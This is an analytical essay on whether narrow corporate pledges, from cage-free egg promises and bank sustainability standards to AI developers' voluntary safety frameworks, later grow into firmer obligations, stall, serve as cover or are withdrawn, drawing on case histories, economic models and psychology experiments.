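# Do narrow first commitments from technology companies grow, stall or fade?

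## What counts as a first commitment, and how to tell growth from a stall

Companies under public pressure often answer their critics with one small promise. A restaurant chain says it will stop buying eggs from caged hens, an advertising company agrees to let people opt out of tracking, or an AI developer publishes a policy on the dangers of its own models. On the day of the announcement, the people who pressed for the promise can't tell whether it is the start of something larger or all they will ever get.

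Corporate pledges can have very different results. In the mid-2010s, about 13% of American laying hens lived outside cages. More than 2,700 companies worldwide then pledged to go cage-free, and *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) puts the American share at 45% by mid-2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause AI development on their own if their models came near set danger limits, but all four had weakened or dropped those pledges by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

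### The promise and its four outcomes

A *first commitment* is a public promise by a company that covers only a small part of what its critics want. It can still be expensive. Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, put the cost of the early American egg pledges to the industry at $7 billion to $9.5 billion. But cage-free hens are still farmed, so the pledge is a very small step for a critic who wants to end animal farming. The same promise can therefore be a first commitment for one campaign group and nearly everything another group wants.

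A narrow first commitment can become a *ratchet*, where broader, stricter or more binding obligations follow and are hard to reverse. It can be a *ceiling*, where the company keeps its word but nothing further follows, or where the promise weakens the case for asking for more. It can be *cover*, improving the company's reputation while its practice barely changes. Or it can end in *retreat*, where the company weakens, postpones or withdraws it.

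The text of the promise stays the same in both a ceiling and a cover, so only the company's practice separates them. A ratchet also needs more than a longer text, since a company can delete a web page in an afternoon, while barns take longer to change. Bollard and Buckland report that almost all the makers of hen housing at the world's largest poultry trade show in 2024 said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. That is better evidence of a ratchet than press releases are.

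### Comparing the promise with its later self, and with practice

We can tell whether a commitment has grown, stalled or faded by comparing the company's original promise with the promise as it stands some years later on four dimensions.

*Scope* is the range of products, countries or activities a promise covers. Kraft Heinz once promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. Its September 2026 policy limits the promise to North America and Europe, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release on LiveNews.co.nz.

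*Strictness* is what the promise requires and by when. The catering company Sodexo made its cage-free egg promise less strict, without changing its scope, by extending the deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where cage-free supply is still developing. Vague wording also makes a promise less strict, because a company can claim to have kept it by doing almost anything.

*Bindingness* describes who, if anyone, can enforce the promise. Nobody can enforce the least binding promises except by embarrassing the company. Anthropic (2026), for example, calls its safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, voluntary. A contract would give a business partner some power to enforce the promise, and a statute would give that power to a regulator or a court.

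*Coverage* is how many firms have made the promise. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Scholars of international relations make similar distinctions when they compare treaties. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) separate obligation (whether rules legally bind a state), precision (how exactly the rules say what it must do) and delegation (whether third parties may interpret and apply them). Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another. For company promises, obligation and delegation are both part of bindingness, and precision is part of strictness.

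A company's practice can differ from its texts, since it may do less than it promised or more. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. In November it delayed the training of its latest model over safety concerns, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the six-week delay in January if safety and security work had not gone far enough, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The policy change alone looks like a retreat. The company's conduct in November was closer to the old promise than to the new policy, although a voluntary delay gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to next time.

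The dimensions can also move in opposite directions. Suppose Pixelhaven, an invented company, hosts photographs and trains AI models on them. It promises to leave out any photograph whose owner objects, and it signs a contract that lets a photographers' association sue if it breaks that promise. Five years later its policy looks more generous, but the contract has lapsed.

| | At the start | Five years later | Change |
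|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Photographs | Photographs, music and text | Wider |
| Strictness | Removal within 30 days | Removal within 30 days | None |
| Bindingness | The association can sue | The company can edit the policy at will | Lower |
| Coverage | One firm | Four firms | Wider |
| Practice | 96 of 100 test objections honoured | 71 of 100 honoured | Worse |

Pixelhaven now protects three kinds of work instead of one, but the association has lost its only means of enforcement. The rows have no common unit, so they can't be added up, and the overall result is mixed. The commitment has become less binding, its scope and coverage have grown, and practice has slipped but is not a sham. The wider scope is not yet a ratchet, because the company could reverse it at any time.

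Real cases can show both growth and retreat. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same revision that introduced regular risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can explain both growth and stalling. A promise might grow, for example, because a company that has already paid for a change gains if the law makes its rivals pay too. It might stall because legislators who see a voluntary fix may lose interest in a compulsory one. The main weakness of theory is that it offers a plausible mechanism for every outcome but doesn't show how often each one operates.

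Experiments on individuals are better at showing cause and effect. Researchers randomly choose people to receive a small request before a larger one, then check whether they agree to the larger one more often than people who never got the small one. The results are hard to apply to companies because a company has shareholders and competitors, and the executives who made a promise may have left by the time it falls due.

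Statistics across firms give direct evidence about companies, but companies choose which promises to make. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the pledges they made to the US government from 2023 onward, and found that early signatories tended to score higher. Signing early may have made these companies more careful, or companies that were already careful may have signed first, and the scores fit both explanations.

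Case histories can show the order of events and sometimes the motives, but they rest on a few dramatic episodes, often narrated by interested parties. Comparing successive versions of a policy shows only what a company said it would do, but it can reveal details that news coverage misses. Williams and Freund, for example, read old versions of Anthropic's policy and pointed to a footnote containing an escape clause, a term that lets a company relax its promise under stated conditions. Many readers had thought the pause commitment was firmer than it was.

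Compliance audits are meant to close that gap. Wang and colleagues broke eight loosely worded commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company's public documents against them, making 480 judgments in all. A company got a point only if its published documents showed that it had met the indicator. Secret compliance therefore scored zero, which matters most where secrecy is reasonable. The average score for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean poor security or good security that the company declined to describe.

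Many of the figures also come from parties with a stake in them. Campaign groups track the egg pledges, often using percentages the companies report themselves. The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. These stakes are a reason to prefer findings that readers can check against the companies' own documents, such as the weakening of the pause pledges, over letter grades, though they don't make the figures wrong.

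### Three traps

**We can't see what would have happened otherwise.** When a company buys more cage-free eggs after promising to, the promise may not be the cause, because several American states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in the same years. Bollard and Buckland, who favour the pledges, concede that the progress of laggards such as Walmart and Kroger may be due mainly to those laws. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, likewise warns in *Tactics In Practice* that timing cannot prove that campaigners' work led companies to fulfil their pledges. If the pledges made the state laws easier to pass, however, crediting the laws alone understates the pledges' effect, and if a pledge prevented a stricter law, the hens might have been better off without it. In AI, nobody recorded what the signatories of the White House commitments would have done without them, and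 Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report this.

**Studying only famous cases gives a distorted picture.** Most people who follow cage-free egg pledges know them from large Western brands, in markets that journalists and campaigners watch. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels were in line with its cage-free commitment in 2025. For Greater China the figure was 0%, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Mukha (2026) writes in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered. Famous failures distort the picture too, because Walmart's backtracking made news while hundreds of smaller companies changed supplier without any coverage. Promises that companies have withdrawn are the hardest to see. In a release carried by Ohlemeier (2026) in *As Cage-Free Egg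 Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, the campaign group the Humane League lists Land O'Lakes, HP Hood and Flowers Foods among food manufacturers that removed their egg policies. A researcher who samples only the pledges still on company websites will miss the ones that were removed.

**Judging before the deadline.** In August 2019 Bollard cited a study's forecast that just under half of companies making new animal welfare pledges would follow through. Most of the American egg pledges were not due until 2025. The usual way to avoid judging pledges too early is to use a *fulfilment rate*, the share of commitments past their deadline that companies have met. By July 2025 that rate was 92% for egg pledges due by 2024, according to The Humane League. Yet only a little over half of all the companies that had pledged, whatever their deadline, had followed through.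 Both figures were accurate, but the higher one left out pledges due in 2025, including one that the supermarket chain Kroger went on to miss, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. It also gave a small bakery's commitment the same weight as a national grocer's.

The timing problem is harder for AI promises, because many of them have a trigger instead of a date. A promise to pause at a danger limit falls due only when a model reaches that limit, so a company may have a clean record only because the promise has never been tested. The company also usually does the measuring itself. Anthropic has argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause.

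### Why people disagree about asking for small things first

Animal advocates disagree partly about what to count. Bollard and Buckland count hens, and estimate that cage-free campaigns have spared more than 300 million of them from cages. PETA, Plant Based Treaty and the other signatories of an open letter from Beyond Cage Free (2026) want donors to move their money from these campaigns to plant-based food. They think success should be measured by the total number of animals farmed. They argue that cage-free systems need more hens to produce the same number of eggs, so they would object to the campaigns even if every company kept its commitment.

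In AI the dispute is more about whether voluntary steps lead to anything further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards a legal framework for the whole industry. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts recruits, who tell rival employers why they turned them down, and the rivals then adopt the practice. That mechanism is real, but the evidence for its strength is a chief executive's testimony about his own firm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Williams and Freund take a position in between. They would rather see a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not honour, but they fear that other firms will treat Anthropic's revision as permission to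 weaken their own commitments.

Part of the disagreement concerns how much a company could lose by taking the next step. Cage-free eggs cost American producers only about 19 cents a dozen more than caged ones, according to Bollard and Buckland, so a food company can work out what agreeing will cost, and campaigners can try to make refusing cost more. An AI company that stops while its competitors continue may lose its place in the industry, and neither the company nor its critics can say beforehand how large that loss could be. People who think this difference is decisive will expect little from small AI promises unless a law holds competitors to them too, while those who think lawmakers copy what a few firms already do will want the small promises first.

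## Theories of why a small commitment grows, stalls or stays empty

A first commitment can make the next one easier for a company to carry out. A restaurant chain that promises cage-free eggs has to find suppliers, write purchasing rules and put someone in charge of checking deliveries. If campaigners later ask for better treatment of the chickens it sells as meat, the chain should have less to set up, because the rules and the person are already in place.

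Something like this may have happened in banking. In 2003 the industry set up the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing the potential social and environmental harm from large infrastructure projects. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied how bankers, consultants and campaigners talked about the standard over the following years. Interviewees often compared it to a Trojan horse. To apply the principles, banks brought in sustainability specialists, who pressed for changes in parts of the bank that the principles did not cover. Haack and colleagues analysed interviews and documents, not lending records, so their study is better evidence of what insiders believed than of what the banks financed.

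Investment can also make the next step harder. An egg farmer who has just borrowed money to build cage-free barns will not welcome a new demand that hens go outdoors. The mechanism therefore predicts growth only where the company can reuse what it has already bought to meet the next demand. It would be weakened if the companies that spent most on the first step were the slowest to take the second.

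A company that has paid for a change may want a law that makes its competitors pay for it too. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. The political scientist David Vogel named a similar pattern between jurisdictions the "California effect", after the state whose strict car-emission rules other governments copied. Carmakers that already built cleaner cars for California had less reason to fight such rules elsewhere, and some reason to support them. Haack and colleagues quote a banker whose only wish was that all banks, including those in large emerging countries, would apply the same rules.

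In this theory, a company that commits early wants the commitment to cover more companies, and perhaps to become binding, but not to become stricter, because it gains most from a law that requires exactly what it already does. Sometimes it may not want even that law. A grocer that advertises its eggs as cage-free loses a selling point once every grocer has to sell them. The theory would be wrong about early movers if they often lobbied against laws that copied their own promises.

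### Holding companies to their own words

Critics can use a company's own statements to press it to do more. The best-known account of this comes from diplomacy. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig set out to explain why the European Union opened membership talks with five Central and Eastern European countries in 1998, when most of its members had little to gain. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early and firm commitment. The applicants could not force one either, since most of them did 40% to 65% of their trade with the Union, while the whole region accounted for no more than about 5% of the Union members' external trade.

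But the Union had always justified itself as a community of Europe's liberal democracies. The applicants and their allies kept pointing out that excluding them would contradict this, and the reluctant governments could not openly object without losing credibility.

Schimmelfennig calls this *rhetorical entrapment*. A speaker publicly endorses a principle, sincerely or not, and later would rather not act on it. Critics then expose the contradiction in front of people whose opinion matters to the speaker, and the speaker complies to protect their reputation. This can work without anyone changing their mind. The opponents of enlargement fell silent, but they may still have disliked the idea.

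A company may be trapped more by the language around a narrow promise than by the promise itself. A pledge to buy cage-free eggs by 2025 doesn't cover chickens raised for meat, but if the same press release talks about caring for animals, campaigners can cite that in their next demand. The company can try to escape in the ways Schimmelfennig lists for governments, by playing down the principle, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing one, such as affordable food. This is harder when the principle is clear and the company has invoked it before.

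Entrapment also works only if the speaker cares. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, which discusses the Union's more recent enlargement debates, concludes that the trap deepens commitment among those already inclined to support enlargement but does not convert sceptics. Campaigners should therefore expect more from half-willing companies with famous brands than from suppliers the public has never heard of. Evidence that exposing a famous brand's contradictions did not affect its later behaviour would count against the theory.

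The Equator Principles offer a partial test. Campaigners complained that banks could join with little more than a press release, and some banks did try to avoid the principles by inventing lower risk categories or relabelling project loans as corporate finance. But in documents from 2007 to 2010, banks increasingly adopted their critics' language and promised training, public reporting and an extension to other kinds of lending. Haack and colleagues call this a "creeping commitment", though they say they can't tell whether the criticism caused it. Many of the promises were also in the future tense.

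The commitment later proved easy to leave. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer signatories by March 2024. They left after changes to the group's governance and rules for signatories, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*. All four said the principles would continue to inform their work.

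Pressure may become unnecessary once enough others have joined. Political scientists who study how standards spread between countries call this a *norm cascade*. Campaigners first persuade governments one at a time. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of countries have adopted the standard. After that, others follow quickly and with little domestic pressure, because they want to belong and be well thought of. Eventually people stop debating the standard. Women's suffrage is the usual example. About twenty countries gave women the vote in the period from the Seneca Falls Convention in 1848 to 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

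Among companies, a cascade would mean that late adopters sign without a campaign against them. Anthropic's "race to the top" argument is a version of the same idea, in which competition for recruits is part of what leads other companies to follow. The theory is hard to apply to companies partly because nobody has a good account of why a norm tips when it does, so a cascade is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Adoption is also harder to verify than it was for suffrage, because women could see on election day whether they had the vote, whereas a company can join a popular standard and change very little. The theory predicts that a commitment will spread to more companies, and evidence against it would be campaigners still having to fight for every new signature after most of an industry had signed.

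Some promises describe a company as its managers would like it to be. *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility (CSR), defends such promises on the grounds that a gap between words and action can stimulate improvement. In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) later argued that improvement is likely when senior people make the aspiration public and when employees or outsiders notice the gap and demand action. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum", for instance, drew caricatures and increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels.

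The pull can also fade. A company that has missed its goal can hide behind vague wording or blame circumstances. Christensen and colleagues also describe "aspirational inflation", in which people hear so many grand aims that they stop expecting any of them to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how ambitious talk first attracts employees' attention and scrutiny, then makes them disengage if managers keep repeating it while the company's practice contradicts it.

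All this work is conceptual, and a theory in which talk may either help or fade can fit almost any outcome. The BP example shows that pressure rose, which is only half of the mechanism. The theory can be tested by comparing aspirations that meet its conditions with those that don't. Clear, public aspirations with attentive critics should change practice more often than vague ones that nobody follows up. If both kinds led to the same results, the talk would not be what changes practice.

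### Doing just enough to prevent a law

A voluntary first step that lowers a company's cost of complying with a law can also make that law seem unnecessary to everyone else. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote a technical director of the American home appliance makers' association who thought that an industry could avoid government regulation only by moving faster than the government. Their paper, published in a journal in 2000, models this as *pre-emption by self-regulation*, in which a voluntary step makes a stricter law less likely by reducing demand for it.

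In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes them a lot of effort, because they have to inform themselves, find one another and agree on a strategy, while firms are few and already know their own costs. If citizens do campaign, both sides spend money to influence the law. Firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

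Consider a simplified example with invented numbers. A law would be worth 8 to citizens and would cost the firm 10, and a successful campaign for it would cost citizens 3. Before anyone campaigns, the firm takes a voluntary step that costs it 4 and is worth 6 to citizens. The law would now be worth only another 2 to citizens, less than the 3 a campaign would cost them, so they don't campaign.

| | Value to citizens | Campaign cost | Citizens' net gain | Firm's total cost |
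|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary step, law follows | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Voluntary step, no campaign | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Voluntary step, then a law | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Voluntary step, then a law after campaigning becomes cheaper | 8 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

If the cost of campaigning falls to 1, perhaps because a new organisation has brought the citizens together, the extra 2 exceeds that cost and the campaign resumes. The firm might then improve its offer. A step worth slightly more than 7 would again leave too little to justify a campaign, and the firm would gain as long as the step cost less than 10. So a ceiling can rise when critics become better organised, even if no law passes.

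If campaigning costs more than 8, citizens will not campaign even when the firm does nothing, so the firm offers nothing because a voluntary step would waste money. If campaigning is almost free, the firm may have to give up nearly everything the law would demand, so it may offer nothing and fight instead. Maxwell and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, except that pre-emption can sometimes be profitable even when organising costs nothing, because lobbying is expensive.

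Citizens in the example do better with the voluntary step (6) than with the law (5) because they save the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues similarly show that, under certain conditions, both firms and citizens are better off when pre-emption succeeds than after a political fight. But they also find that such fights produce weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation can be even further from that ideal. The model also assumes that the people who campaign are the ones who benefit. Hens can't lobby, so a deal that suits the shoppers who campaign for them may still leave the hens worse off than a law would.

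The paper's evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals, whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required the cuts. A new law had made companies report their releases, which made it easier for citizens to inform themselves. States with higher estimated membership in conservation groups per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Maxwell and colleagues estimated membership from other traits of each state because pollution might itself affect how many people join. The results are consistent with the idea that firms clean up when they fear regulation, but environmentalists may also have put pressure on firms directly. The results also do not show that the cuts prevented any particular law.

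Two assumptions in the model help to explain why a first commitment might stay small in one industry and grow in another. The first is that all firms are identical, so none has already paid for a change that its rivals have yet to make, and none can gain from a law that raises rivals' costs. The second is that firms coordinate, which makes it easier to pre-empt a law because each firm would otherwise prefer the others to pay for preventing it. The opinion experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* also suggest that coordination helps, since voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry took part. A few early movers should therefore be a better sign of a coming law than a modest pledge that everyone signs. If demand for a law stayed just as strong after an industry-wide pledge, the pre-emption theory would have failed.

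### Promises without practice

Unlike the citizens in the example, real critics often can't see exactly what a firm has done, so the firm may be able to satisfy them by doing less. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan, whose 1977 work Haack and colleagues summarise, argued that organisations face social expectations that conflict with running efficiently, so they meet those expectations on the surface and leave their core activities unchanged. This gap between policy and practice is the classic form of *decoupling*, and it protects a company from criticism for as long as outsiders judge it by its policy.

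The gap between what a company promises and what it does is not always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unplanned. An executive may sincerely announce a policy that purchasing managers in another country have never read. Critics who assume bad faith may then overlook the company's need for a budget and someone in charge.

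An organisation can close that gap by doing what its policy requires and still not achieve the policy's purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argue that this second gap, between means and ends, is now more common and more consequential than the first. A campaign group quoted in the Equator Principles study made this complaint about a bank that had financed 20 projects and turned down 66, saying nobody knew whether the decisions had improved anything for people or the environment.

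Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect than a broken promise because the organisation does what it promised and so passes a compliance audit. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to build ever more complicated internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. The accumulating policies and reports can look like a commitment that keeps growing. Critics can tell the difference only by measuring the result they originally wanted.

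Haack and colleagues offer tentative evidence that hypocrisy is temporary, because campaigners and a company's own staff keep pushing for practice to match the policy. A company can also end the hypocrisy by dropping the policy. The theory that commitments serve as cover predicts the widest gaps between policy and practice where practice is hard to observe, so it would lose support if independent inspectors regularly found that companies in such areas had kept their promises.

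### Promises that their makers can withdraw

Maxwell and colleagues assume that a firm can't undo its voluntary step, for example because it has built the change into its production technology or sold an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Many corporate promises are easier to undo. If the firm in the example withdraws its step after the citizens' group has disbanded, a law would again be worth 8 to citizens. But rebuilding the group might now cost 9, in which case citizens wouldn't campaign and the firm would avoid both the law and its promise.

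A firm might also withdraw a promise it meant to keep, because the cost of keeping it depends on what its rivals do. A bank that refuses to finance a coal plant gives up the fee. If every bank refuses, the plant may never open, but if a competitor lends the money, the first bank has lost business without reducing emissions. Each departure from a joint promise makes it more expensive for the remaining firms to keep and less effective. Companies that foresee this may include an escape clause from the start.

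Members' threats to leave seem to have helped keep the promise weak at the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which was set up in 2021 to coordinate the industry's efforts to cut carbon emissions. In 2022 several large American banks reportedly threatened to leave over stricter enforcement, and the alliance then made clear that it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Six big American banks later left anyway, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to wind the alliance up (Insurance Journal, 2025). The sister group for asset managers survived by dropping its requirement that members commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

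Besides pressure from rivals, the banks faced pressure from some American lawmakers, who alleged that membership in the alliance breached antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Maxwell and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that antitrust authorities should let industries coordinate on voluntary steps of this kind. In their model, government threatens only firms that do too little, but these lawmakers thought the banks were doing too much. A promise made to please some politicians had exposed the banks to attack from others. The banks gave no official reasons for leaving, so outsiders can't tell how much each pressure mattered.

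### Conditions and predicted outcomes

The theories disagree most about wide participation. In a norm cascade, it is a sign that a standard is taking hold, while in the pre-emption model it makes a law less likely. Both could be right about the same pledge, since every company in an industry might adopt it without it ever becoming binding.

| Condition | Predicted outcome | Evidence against the prediction |
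|---|---|---|
| The next demand can reuse staff, suppliers or equipment | Ratchet | The firms that invested most are slowest to go further |
| A few firms have paid for a change and their rivals have not | Ratchet, mainly in coverage and bindingness | Early movers oppose laws that copy their own promises |
| A firm with a reputation to protect has endorsed a clear principle | Ratchet | Exposing contradictions changes nothing |
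| Many respected firms have already joined | Wider coverage, with no guarantee of changed practice | Campaigners still have to fight for each new signature |
| A whole industry takes a modest step, and campaigning is costly | Ceiling | Demand for a law stays as strong as before |
| Outsiders can't observe practice | Cover | Inspectors find that practice matches policy |
| Firms can rewrite the promise, and rivals do not match it | Retreat | Firms keep costly promises after rivals drop theirs |

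## Experiments and statistics from outside the technology industry

Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether people who agree to something small become more likely to agree to something large. In the first of two California experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), a caller telephoned some housewives and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours and list every household product. Of the 36 women who had first been asked about soap, 19 agreed (53%), compared with 8 of the 36 who had received no earlier call (22%).

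In the second experiment, a visitor asked residents to sign a petition or display a small sign, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them, along with residents who had not been visited before, to allow a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of the residents without an earlier visit agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a small safe-driving sign. Even among those first asked to sign the petition about California's beauty, about 47% agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with such things.

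Later experiments on this *foot-in-the-door effect* mostly produced much smaller differences. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) pooled them and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the opposite direction. *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) explained some of the variation. The effect is stronger when people carry out the first request and when the second looks like a continuation of it. It can reverse when the same person makes the second request straight after the first. If companies behaved like these individuals, campaigners would do better to ask for a second commitment only after a company had kept its first.

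Many corporate promises come about when campaigners ask for a great deal, the company refuses, and the two sides settle on something smaller. Psychologists call this the *door-in-the-face* technique. A replication register, FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, lists a direct replication from 2021 in which about as many people complied as in the original 1975 experiment. The technique helps explain why a company agrees to the smaller request, but it gives no reason to expect the company to agree to the larger one later.

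### When a good deed becomes an excuse

A first good deed can also make people less careful about the next decision, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some students the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. Those students were then more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated industry would suit a man better than a woman.

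Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies, with more than 7,000 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the ordinary differences between people. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some researchers who found no effect did not publish their results. Kuper and Bott (2019) applied two statistical corrections for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* and found a smaller effect with one and essentially none with the other.

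A more recent meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues found a much larger effect in experiments where somebody else could see the first good deed. This matters for companies because their promises are public. It also suggests that licensing is closely tied to reputation. People who have shown others that they are decent may worry less about what others will think of their next choice.

The foot-in-the-door effect and moral licensing make opposite predictions about what follows a first step. Fishbach and Dhar (2005) proposed in *Goals as Excuses or Guides* that the outcome depends on how people interpret that step. People who take it as a sign of what they care about tend to continue, while people who take it as progress tend to relax. In one of their experiments, dieters whom the researchers had led to believe that they were doing well were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over an apple.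 By this account, a company that describes its first promise as a statement of principle should be easier to persuade to go further than one that describes it as having solved the problem.

Neither effect transfers directly to a company, because its next commitment has to pass legal and budget review, and possibly a board vote. At most, the experiments describe the people inside the company who argue for or against doing more.

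In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) used archival records on 49 Fortune 500 firms to look for licensing in companies themselves. They found that firms with more socially responsible conduct in the past tended to have more irresponsible conduct later, especially where the chief executive made a public show of being moral. This fits the theory well, but 49 firms may be too few to rely on. The study was also observational, and large, famous companies might have more of both kinds of conduct on record because more people are watching them. The study is a reason to check whether a company's other behaviour gets worse after a pledge, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

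### Voluntary steps and support for a law

The pre-emption model predicts that a modest voluntary step will reduce demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested this prediction with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Neil Malhotra, Michael Tomz and Benoît Monin, the psychologist who had also worked on moral credentials, wrote the paper, and the bird conservation society Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation.

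The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for a company's critics. Voters might be satisfied by a voluntary programme because they know little about the subject, but activists and officials know more and have more influence over what becomes law. Still, experiments like these measure opinions in a survey, whereas in a real dispute the company's opponents would be telling the same people how little the programme does.

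Six experiments from 2019 tested whether such information matters, using a carbon tax and a *nudge*, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any option. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Others could also adopt a nudge that would enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. These participants could pick the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Many gave up the tax even though choosing the nudge did not require them to.

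| Participants and policies | Support for tax without nudge | Support for tax with nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants, green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants, same policies | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, with the tax's costs to households stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, costs stressed again | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online participants, costs stressed, retirement savings nudge instead | 44% | 44% |

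A nudge about pensions did not change support for the carbon tax (last row), which helps to rule out that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Instead, they seem to have treated the green energy nudge as a substitute for the tax. However, the drop in support varied a lot in size, and the differences in the second and third rows could plausibly have arisen by chance.

The researchers also varied the order of the questions. Among 321 graduates of a public policy school, 76% of those who considered the carbon tax first supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. About half of the graduates had held a job that influenced public policy, so expertise did not prevent the effect. In a separate experiment with members of the public, considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

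A final experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% among participants who also learned, before deciding on the tax, that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions, and 73% among those who learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge. The drop from 70% to 60% was of borderline statistical significance, so the evidence that these messages remove the effect is weaker than the figures suggest. Still, it suggests that critics can, with little downside, welcome a company's first promise while continuing to tell people how much of the problem it leaves untouched.

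All of these choices were hypothetical, and the nudge was a government policy, so a company's promise might work differently. People might trust a company less than a government to follow through, which would weaken the effect, or they might like a company's promise more because it involves no new rules.

People's own efforts can have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel asked about 12,000 people there whether they supported a higher carbon tax. Half also received a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. Stanford News reported in 2017 that people given the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax.

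Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes showed the largest increase in opposition to government action. A checklist with only one very easy action made no difference. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), he attributes the increased opposition to people thinking that enough progress had already been made. He also tested whether people became more opposed because they felt morally good about themselves, as a licensing account would suggest, but the result was inconclusive.

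The result for the single easy action suggests that a promise can be too small to pre-empt anything. Similarly, in Maxwell and colleagues' model, a voluntary step discourages citizens from campaigning only if it is worth enough to them. A fairly good corporate pledge might therefore reduce demand for a law more than a trivial one, which might not reduce it at all.

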